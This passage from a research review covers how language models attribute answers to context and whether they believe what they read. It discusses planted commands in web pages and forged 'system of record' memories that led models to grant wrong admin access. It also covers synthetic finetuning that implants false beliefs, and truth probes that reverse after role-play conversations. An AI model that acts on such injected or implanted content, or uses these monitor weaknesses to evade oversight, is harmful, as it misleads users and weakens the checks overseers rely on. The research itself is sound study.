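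The score for a sentence sums the divergence over the tokens of the response. Compared with earlier methods, including ContextCite, this improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average and was up to three times as fast. ContextCite with 32 deletions still takes less computation for contexts of more than 32 sentences, but it is less accurate. Accuracy here means picking the sentence that the dataset marks as containing the answer, so the test partly rewards finding sentences that support the answer rather than sentences that caused the model to give it. The divergence is also never negative, so it shows that a sentence changed the predictions but not whether it made the response more or less likely. A ContextCite weight can be negative if the sentence made the response less likely.

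*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) explicitly aims to find passages that support an answer. Its method applies to language models that developers have turned into classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers without writing text. A linear probe on attention is trained to predict the effect of deleting each passage. The probe adds 2% to 7% to the classifier's running time and is 68 to 88 times as fast as ContextCite with 128 deletions. On 3,279 questions, the probe found human-annotated evidence more often than actual deletion did, although it was trained only on the effects of deletions. It could also find evidence for the correct answer when the classifier had chosen a wrong one. This helps someone checking the answer, but it means that a highlighted passage may not be what the classifier relied on.

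These methods come with measured accuracy but no guarantees. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved how many runs are necessary to estimate the effect of deleting each token to within an error of about ε:

number of runs ∝ √(log(1/ε)) ÷ ε

Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many runs, but the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that the model is stable, which roughly means that the combined effects of removing many tokens at once fade quickly as the number of tokens grows. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

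### The same score for belief, report and rebuttal

The numbers in the following example are invented. A user gives a model an article and asks what it says about a new vaccine. With the full article, the model's response has a probability of 0.88. Without the sentence "The vaccine failed", the same response has a probability of 0.12. The drop in log-odds is:

log(0.88 ÷ 0.12) − log(0.12 ÷ 0.88) = 1.99 − (−1.99) = 3.98

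Deleting a sentence about where the trial took place lowers the probability only to 0.86, a drop of 0.18. The response clearly depends on the sentence about the failure. But the calculation uses only the probability of the response, so it would give the same result for three very different responses:

| Response | Probability with the sentence | Probability without it | Drop in log-odds | Treats the claim as true? |
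|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The vaccine failed." | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.98 | Yes |
| "The article claims that the vaccine failed." | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.98 | Not necessarily |
| "The article wrongly claims that the vaccine failed." | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.98 | No |

A model is unlikely to write any of these responses if the article never mentions a failure. A rebuttal can depend on a claim as strongly as a repetition does, so attribution measures how much the claim influenced the response, not whether the model endorses it.

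A high attribution score also doesn't show that a model obeyed a command. In tests with web pages and other texts that contained planted commands, ContextCite ranked the command as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues were looking for commands that had changed the model's response, so a high score was a good warning sign. But if a model ignores a planted command and warns its user about it, its response still depends on the command, so the command would get a high score too.

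In the table, the wording of the response shows whether the model accepts the claim, but wording is not always so clear. A model that writes "The vaccine failed" may be faithfully summarizing the article, and a model that writes "the article claims" may still rely on the claim in its next answer. Researchers need to do more than compare answers with and without the sentence.

One option is to change a fact in the context and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the supplied passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the model the same question again. If the model gives the false value, it took that value from the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory. But this doesn't show whether the model believes the passages, because its answer would also change if it were only reporting accurately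 what they say.

Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model Abbas and colleagues tested, sometimes reported a value without endorsing it. In 140 cases, about a quarter of those recorded, it gave the false value from the passages, stated the value it remembered, and wrote that the source seemed to be wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context, which is correct about the source of the false value, but the model had rejected that value.

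To test for belief, researchers could ask the model for a decision that depends on the claim, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example. They could ask whether a clinic should order the vaccine for next winter, without mentioning the article. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.30 when the article lacks the sentence about the failure. If adding the sentence raises the probability to 0.90, the model is acting on the claim. If the probability stays near 0.30, the model may have reported the claim without accepting it.

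This test also needs a control, because mentioning a failure at all might make the model more cautious. A second version of the article could say that the vaccine failed in a film. If this raises the probability of "no" just as much, mentioning the failure affects the answer whether or not the article presents it as fact. For a planted command, the equivalent test is whether the model carries it out.

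### When the model already knows the answer

A low attribution score is also ambiguous. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected every part of the context to score low when a model answered from parametric knowledge, which is what it had learned in training. But a relevant sentence that the model read may also score low if the model would have given the same answer without it. When an article confirms what a model learned in training, the model can treat all of it as true, and every sentence may still score close to zero.

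Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution scores depend on a model's existing knowledge. They trained three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents. Each test question came with six supporting passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the training. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after the training. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The passages had not changed, so the scores depended on the model's knowledge as well as on the text.

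Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels are not ideal, because a model may still read a passage that was in its training data. But the result doesn't support the idea that a low score identifies knowledge from training.

Abbas and colleagues' substitutions provide a more direct label, because they show whether an individual answer followed the passages or memory. On questions with five retrieved passages each, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% in the largest. It was 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The share also depended on how false the new date was:

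| Change to the date | Answers from memory, Qwen2.5-7B | Answers from memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The models were more likely to keep to the original date when the false one was far from it. This suggests that a model's prior knowledge affects whether it adopts a claim from its context. However, most answers followed even the most implausible dates. The prompts asked for answers based on the passages, so a model could have given the false date without accepting it as true.

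Citations did not show which answers came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers cited a passage, about the same share as answers from the passages. Programs that check whether a passage supports an answer did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory can cite a passage that agrees with what it has already written, which is a good reason to doubt support checks when memory and context agree. But in the experiment, the passages no longer contained the remembered date, so the checkers also missed a contradiction.

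Methods that delete passages did little better. ContextCite scored an AUC of 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, and deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across the six models. Abbas and colleagues suggest that deleting a passage lowers support for every possible answer instead of forcing a choice between the remembered value and the one in the text. The best method compared the model's predictions for the date itself with and without the passages, with an average AUC of about 0.79.

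Even this comparison mainly detected what the model already knew, rather than whether its answer came from memory. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce the date without any passages, it answered from memory in only 13.2% of cases, compared with 2.9% when it could not. Among the facts the model knew, the AUC fell to 0.651. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector is not accurate enough for practical use.

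Memory can compete with a model's own reasoning too. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put misleading cues into models' reasoning and corrupted the answers the models could retrieve from memory. Both changes affected the final answers. An answer therefore does not always depend on the reasoning the model writes before it, which matters for judging whether the model endorses that reasoning.

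### Reading the source from internal states

Deletion tests compare only a model's outputs, but its internal states may retain information about an answer's source that the outputs don't show. To train a probe to detect the source, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created such answers by ensuring that only one source was available.

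They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and selected names of people, places and other things. They tested in three ways whether a model could recall each name without the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the name from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. If it could not, they left the name in and removed a different one, so both kinds of passage had a name missing. Each passage ended with a cue for the model to complete, such as "The capital is called". This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

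The main probe learns how much weight α to give the internal state *h* at each layer, and then applies an ordinary linear classifier to the weighted sum:

probability that the answer came from memory = σ( *w* · Σ α(layer) *h*(layer) + *b* )

Brink and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives both classes equal weight. The linear probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer. At the last token of the name, a small neural network did best, reaching 0.96 on Mistral 7B. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording contained some, but not most, of the information needed to classify the answers.

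The linear probe also worked on two other sets of questions without further training, with accuracies from 0.94 to at least 0.99. Every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer, and no question in the other set had a passage, so a probe that detected only whether a passage was present would also have done well. Brink and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by pairing questions that the models could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory.

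Both probes did worse when an unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and the neural network probe's fell to 0.541, close to chance. The researchers had not checked that the passages were unrelated in meaning, so some of the labels may have been wrong. But the drop suggests that the probes partly detect whether the answer appears in the text, rather than whether the model took it from there.

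The source of an answer is hardest to check in the situation most common in practice, when the model knows the answer and also has a relevant passage. In this situation, the probe traced 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe does more than detect stored facts. However, no independent label showed which source the models had used, and a probe that detected whether the answer appeared in the text would give a similar result.

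The probe's readings helped predict mistakes. When the passage was irrelevant and the answer had to come from the model's memory, relying on the passage raised the error rate by up to about 70%. When the answer was in the passage but not in the model's memory, relying on memory raised it by about 30%. The study did not test whether changing the internal states would make the model switch sources.

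Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, address the case where memory and context agree. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring, takes its name and basic idea from research on reality monitoring in people. It runs the model once with the retrieved text and once without it, and compares the internal states at the last token. At each layer, the method measures how far the state has moved along a chosen direction *d*:

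shift = ( *h* with the text − *h* without the text ) · *d*

The direction is the one along which these differences vary most across a set of examples. A classifier then combines the shifts from different layers to predict whether the text was in the model's training data. If it was, the model could have produced the same content from memory.

Yu and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 250 short Wikipedia passages each. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Methods that used only the probability of the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. Removing all the measurements of the model's outputs barely changed the average result, so nearly all the useful information came from internal states.

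The classifier predicts whether a model has seen a text before, but, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show whether a particular answer came from memory. A model may answer from its context even when it has seen the passage before, just as a person may check a quotation they know by heart.

It is also uncertain whether the classifier detects familiarity. Yu and colleagues treated Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as familiar and those from after February 2018 as unfamiliar. But all nine models came out in 2024, so their training data may have included many of the newer passages. The classifier could be responding to another difference between the older and newer texts. A control that matched passages by topic changed the AUC by less than 0.06, but it did not match them by age.

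Results on other data add to this doubt. AUCs were between 0.84 and 0.97 on a collection of books, where the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from different groups of books. They fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, no better than guessing, on MIMIR, another set of Wikipedia texts. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in where the MIMIR texts came from. But such differences would normally make two groups easier to tell apart, and similar differences in the book collection did not prevent high scores.

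They also added random noise to blocks of layers. Noise in layers 4 to 8 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lowered the AUC by about 0.4, while noise in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered it by about 0.02. The classifier therefore depends on information from the Qwen layers, but because the experiment measured the classifier's accuracy and not the model's answers, it does not show that the model uses this information to choose between memory and context.

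A stronger test would combine these approaches by using Abbas and colleagues' substitutions to label individual answers, then training a probe on the model's internal states from the original questions, before any substitution. Abbas and colleagues tested only signals from the model's output probabilities, and its internal states may contain more information about an answer's source. The test would be most informative on facts the model already knows, where the output signals were least reliable.

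## When a claim in the context is treated as true

Tracing an answer back to a sentence does not show whether the model believes the sentence. To test for belief, researchers often look for a truth direction, along which the model's internal states for true and false statements differ. If the state for "the vaccine failed" moves towards the true side after the model reads an article claiming this, the model may have accepted the claim, depending on what the direction measures.

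### Finding a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2 models using short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". To find which internal states affect whether the model judges a statement true, they swapped states between a prompt containing the claim that Chicago is in Canada and one containing the same claim about Toronto. One group of influential states was around the statement's last word and full stop. They averaged these states separately for true and false statements, and took the difference between the two averages as the truth direction.

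In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The probes were not simply detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements like this.

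Steering gave a less clear result. Marks and Tegmark built a direction from statements about cities and added it to the 13-billion-parameter model's states for false Spanish translations. This moved the model's verdicts 85% of the way to those for true translations. Subtracting the direction from the states for true translations moved the verdicts 97% of the way to those for false ones. However, a direction built from likely and unlikely text moved the verdicts 70% and 54% of the way, although it classified statements poorly. An effect on the verdict is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

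These experiments also don't show whether the direction represents what is true, what the writer believes, or what a helpful assistant would say. "Denver is in Colorado" is true, and normally its writer would believe it and a helpful assistant would say it, so a direction that tracked any one of these would pass the same tests. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limit, since uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief. Researchers need text in which the three differ, such as a conversation where the assistant makes false claims.

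### Claims that change sides during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used conversations of this kind, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in and recorded its internal state at the word "Yes" or "No". A probe then learned to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarised its performance as a margin:

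margin = Σ ( φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer) )

Here φ is the probe's score, and the sum runs over all questions. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

When the user announced that it was opposite day and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the first version of the probe reversed, giving a negative margin. It had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to its training, so that it had to identify the factual answer in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

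Even the improved probe reversed during two longer conversations. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither script, and the researchers simply inserted them as its conversation history. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, but roughly the same as before for general facts. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

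| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The chakras results are easier to interpret, because the correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are disputed.

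The effect appeared about a third of the way through the layers, where the probe first became reliable, and lasted through the later ones. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of inserting a script, the margin reversed in much the same way.

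Fiction had a much weaker effect. The user asked for a science-fiction story, and the assistant's turn contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, changed it a little more. Since both stories were in the assistant's turn, the assistant tag alone can't explain the reversals in the conversations. The explicit pretence probably mattered, but the stories also differed from the conversations in content. A cleaner test would present the same claims both as the assistant's own and as part of a story.

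### Belief or role

The model may have come to believe the claims about chakras, or the probe may track what the assistant would say, given how the conversation has portrayed it. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second reading. Their best evidence comes from a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious. The margin moved back and forth depending on which side the model was playing, and beliefs don't usually change that way. In the chakras conversation, the margin also moved part of the way back after one further exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier answers.

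They also see it as evidence for role play that inserted and genuine conversations have similar effects. This evidence is weaker, because an inserted conversation could change a model's beliefs just as well as one the model took part in.

A different experiment makes the role reading more plausible by showing that a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model's commitment to it is shallow. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts designed to make false claims as convincing as possible, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F. Ordinary truth probes then classified most of the false claims as true and the correct alternatives as false, except when the claims were absurd. Yet the model often abandoned the claims when told to scrutinise them or when another model argued against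 them.

If the role reading is right, a truth probe is reliable only while the assistant is playing a truthful role. A monitor that searched for statements the model represents as false would miss the false claims in the chakras conversation. Steering could also backfire. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, steering along the same direction made it more likely to answer "no" to the chakras questions. The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation.

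A stable representation of truth may still exist alongside the one that changes. The probe's training included only empty and opposite-day prompts, so it did not penalize reliance on signals that change with other kinds of roles. Researchers could train a probe on many role plays in which characters make both true and false claims, then test whether it remains accurate with new characters.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) addresses the same problem by comparing claims that people in a character's era believed with claims that were false for that era. For example, a model playing a medieval astronomer should say that the Sun goes round the Earth. If a probe classifies this claim as true but other falsehoods as false, it is tracking the character's beliefs, which it could do even if the model is only acting. A stronger test would follow the conversation about chakras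 with a decision outside the role, such as whether a hospital leaflet should recommend chakra healing.

### How context changes the line between true and false

A truth direction can also change without reversing. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured these changes in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant text, and recorded its internal state just before it answered. The truth vector for a statement is the difference between the state before a true answer and the state before a false one:

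*v* = *h*(true answer) − *h*(false answer)

They then compared the vector with context, *v*c, with the vector without it, *v*n. One measure is the angle between them, and the other compares their squared lengths:

θ = arccos( *v*c · *v*n ÷ (|*v*c| |*v*n|) )

relative magnitude = |*v*c|² ÷ |*v*n|²

In an invented example with two dimensions, a text changes the vector from (2, 0) to (2, 2). The vector turns by 45 degrees, and its squared length doubles from 4 to 8.

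In the early layers, the vectors with and without context were nearly at right angles. They became much more similar in the middle layers, then either stayed similar or diverged again. Context usually made the vectors longer in the middle layers, but its effect in the final layer was less consistent, with average relative magnitudes from 0.85 to 1.34 depending on the model and dataset.

Texts that contradicted a model's existing knowledge turned the vector most consistently. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. The difference was 12 to 17 degrees in Mistral Nemo 12B, but smaller in the other two models.

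These numbers probably don't measure truth. For any one statement, the two states also differ in whether the model has to support or refute it. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors but leave the angle and the relative magnitude unchanged, so the measures would be the same whether the statement was true or false. They show how a text changes the model's representation of two opposing answers, but not which answer the model believes.

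Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied the effect of statements that are neither true nor false. Some came from well-known fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers put 100 such statements before a question about a real fact and asked 21 open models whether the fact was true, false or neither. The retraction rate measures how often a model changed its mind about facts that it had previously accepted:

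retraction rate = accepted facts that the model no longer calls true ÷ all facts that it accepted before

For facts about cities, the median rate was 51% to 53% after statements with invented names and 27% after fictional ones. For definitions of words, it was 49% to 67% after statements with invented names and 34% after fictional ones. These failures are striking because the models had learned nothing that contradicted the facts. But a long list of nonsense may have led the models to expect "neither" to be the right answer, without changing what they believed.

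Dies and colleagues ran a matching test on internal states by retraining a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The probe's classification of real facts changed in under 8% of cases. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the probe's labels and did not record the model's states after it had read the misleading list. The result therefore does not show that the models went on believing the facts while giving different answers.

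### Telling someone's belief from a fact

A model that separates content from endorsement should be able to say what somebody believes without agreeing with it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) tested this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions. In one task, a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?". The answer is yes even if X is false. The models answered correctly 54.4% of the time when users stated their own false beliefs, compared with 80.7% for a third person's beliefs.

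In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) extended the first-person task to 18 expressions and ten open models, including Qwen 3.5. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones for "I believe" and 50 points higher for "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower for "I seriously doubt". Models also acknowledged a false belief much less often when the user was 100% confident than when the user was 80% confident.

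The models' reasoning points to a cause. In a sample of reasoning from the tests, 42.9% of answers mainly checked whether the claim was true. These answers were right about the user's false beliefs only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. Nguyen and Salim then told the models to check the facts, allowed them to, or forbade it. The table shows how often the models correctly acknowledged a belief in a false claim:

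| The user says | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

The models seem to confuse reporting a belief with evaluating the claim, since they can often report the belief once they stop evaluating the claim. However, the correct answer was always yes, so an instruction that made the models more likely to answer yes would also have raised the scores.

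Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in a further experiment, where they reduced the models' attention to the claim while they answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When the model was asked whether the false claim was true, where the correct answer is "no", its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. The intervention had little or mixed effect on the other nine models.

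In this failure, the model relies so heavily on its own assessment of the claim that it misreports the user's. This is the opposite of treating whatever the context contains as true.

### Hearsay that turns into fact

A model can discount a doubtful claim only if the text marks it as doubtful. Agents that work across many sessions often rely on memory software, which condenses conversations into short facts for later use. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that two such products, mem0 and LangMem, removed the signs of doubt. When a user casually mentioned that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted, mem0 stored her clearance as "admin".

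Kwon then had five models decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access. Her real clearance was the much lower "viewer". To find out what the models responded to, Kwon wrote the false memory directly into the prompt in seven ways and measured how often they wrongly granted access:

| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
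| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, as stated by a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, from a forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumour has it that Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| A user thinks that Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same claim, recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

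The 81% figure recurs because of the mix of requests in the test, so it is not evidence of how the models differ. Naming a user as the source made a clear difference only for Haiku. Hedging the claim greatly reduced wrong decisions in every model, but some hedges worked poorly, and most models treated "reportedly" much like a plain assertion.

The same error happened without any false statement. In one set of conversations, Alice had been an administrator but lost this status in a session that the memory software never received. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the memory and the model granted none of her requests.

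This resembles the sleeper effect, except that people can regain their distrust when reminded of the source. The software deletes the hedge when it writes the memory, so the agent can't recover it and has no sign that the claim was ever uncertain.

Adding a warning later worked less well than keeping the original wording. Kwon labelled the stored memories as unverified, but the models still wrongly granted an average of 38% of requests with mem0 and 37% with LangMem. With software that stored each message word for word, the average was 17%, although Qwen granted 72%. A direct order not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but the models then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. They made the right decisions when they could also check a staff directory.

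These are small, constructed tests in which the memory was usually the only information about Alice's clearance. In a company whose policy is to trust stored clearances, granting the requests would be reasonable. The comparison between wordings is more informative than the rates, because it shows that the models act differently when the text presents a claim as uncertain.

### Training on text marked as false

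A warning in the training data has to work differently from one in the context, because the text is no longer available to the model when it answers. Slocum and colleagues tested whether such warnings prevent a model from learning false claims. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented texts, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treat a false claim as true. Without warnings, this method often produced beliefs that the model applied to related problems and defended in arguments.

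They then began every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. When asked directly about the documents, the models easily recognised them as false.

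One kind of warning did prevent the false beliefs. The researchers trained a model on chats whose system prompt set out the false claims, said that they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the prompt, the model no longer showed the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary knowledge. Alternatively, the training may have done less to store the claims in the model because it could take its answers from the system prompt. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warnings on the documents also summarised the false claims and failed to prevent the beliefs. The same instruction to pretend was also less effective at the top of documents than in chats.

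Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to remove the difference between reporting a claim and believing it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, and each document began with its claim in a special tag. They then put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning their source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always cited the prompt.

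The training also changed the model's internal states. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in the middle layers. In the original model, these words were much more common when the tag contained a false claim than when there was no claim. In the trained model, they were about as rare with a false claim in the tag as with a true one. The original model therefore registered the claim as false, and the training largely removed this signal.

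The trained model may not have fully believed the claims, even though the falsity signal disappeared. It gave up the claims under pressure more often than models trained on a single claim did. Its falsity signal was also weaker for false statements outside the tag, so the training may have partly suppressed the signal in general.

These results only partly fit the prediction that rejection is an extra step. In training, models absorbed plausible claims despite an explicit warning but resisted absurd ones, much as people reject false statements more easily when they have relevant knowledge. But when the claim was still in the context, models often discounted it. Kwon's models acted on hedged claims much less often, and the original Qwen3-8B registered false claims as false without a warning. Gilbert's account, in which people accept a claim in the course of understanding it, does not predict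 this discounting.

The difference may arise because training rewards a model for predicting the next word of a document, and those words are the same with or without a warning at the top. Training does not reward the model for rejecting what it predicts. The human research also suggests that a warning works better when it supplies an alternative. Researchers could test this in models by adding the correct facts to Slocum and colleagues' longer warning, which identified the false parts, and checking whether models then stop learning the plausible claims.
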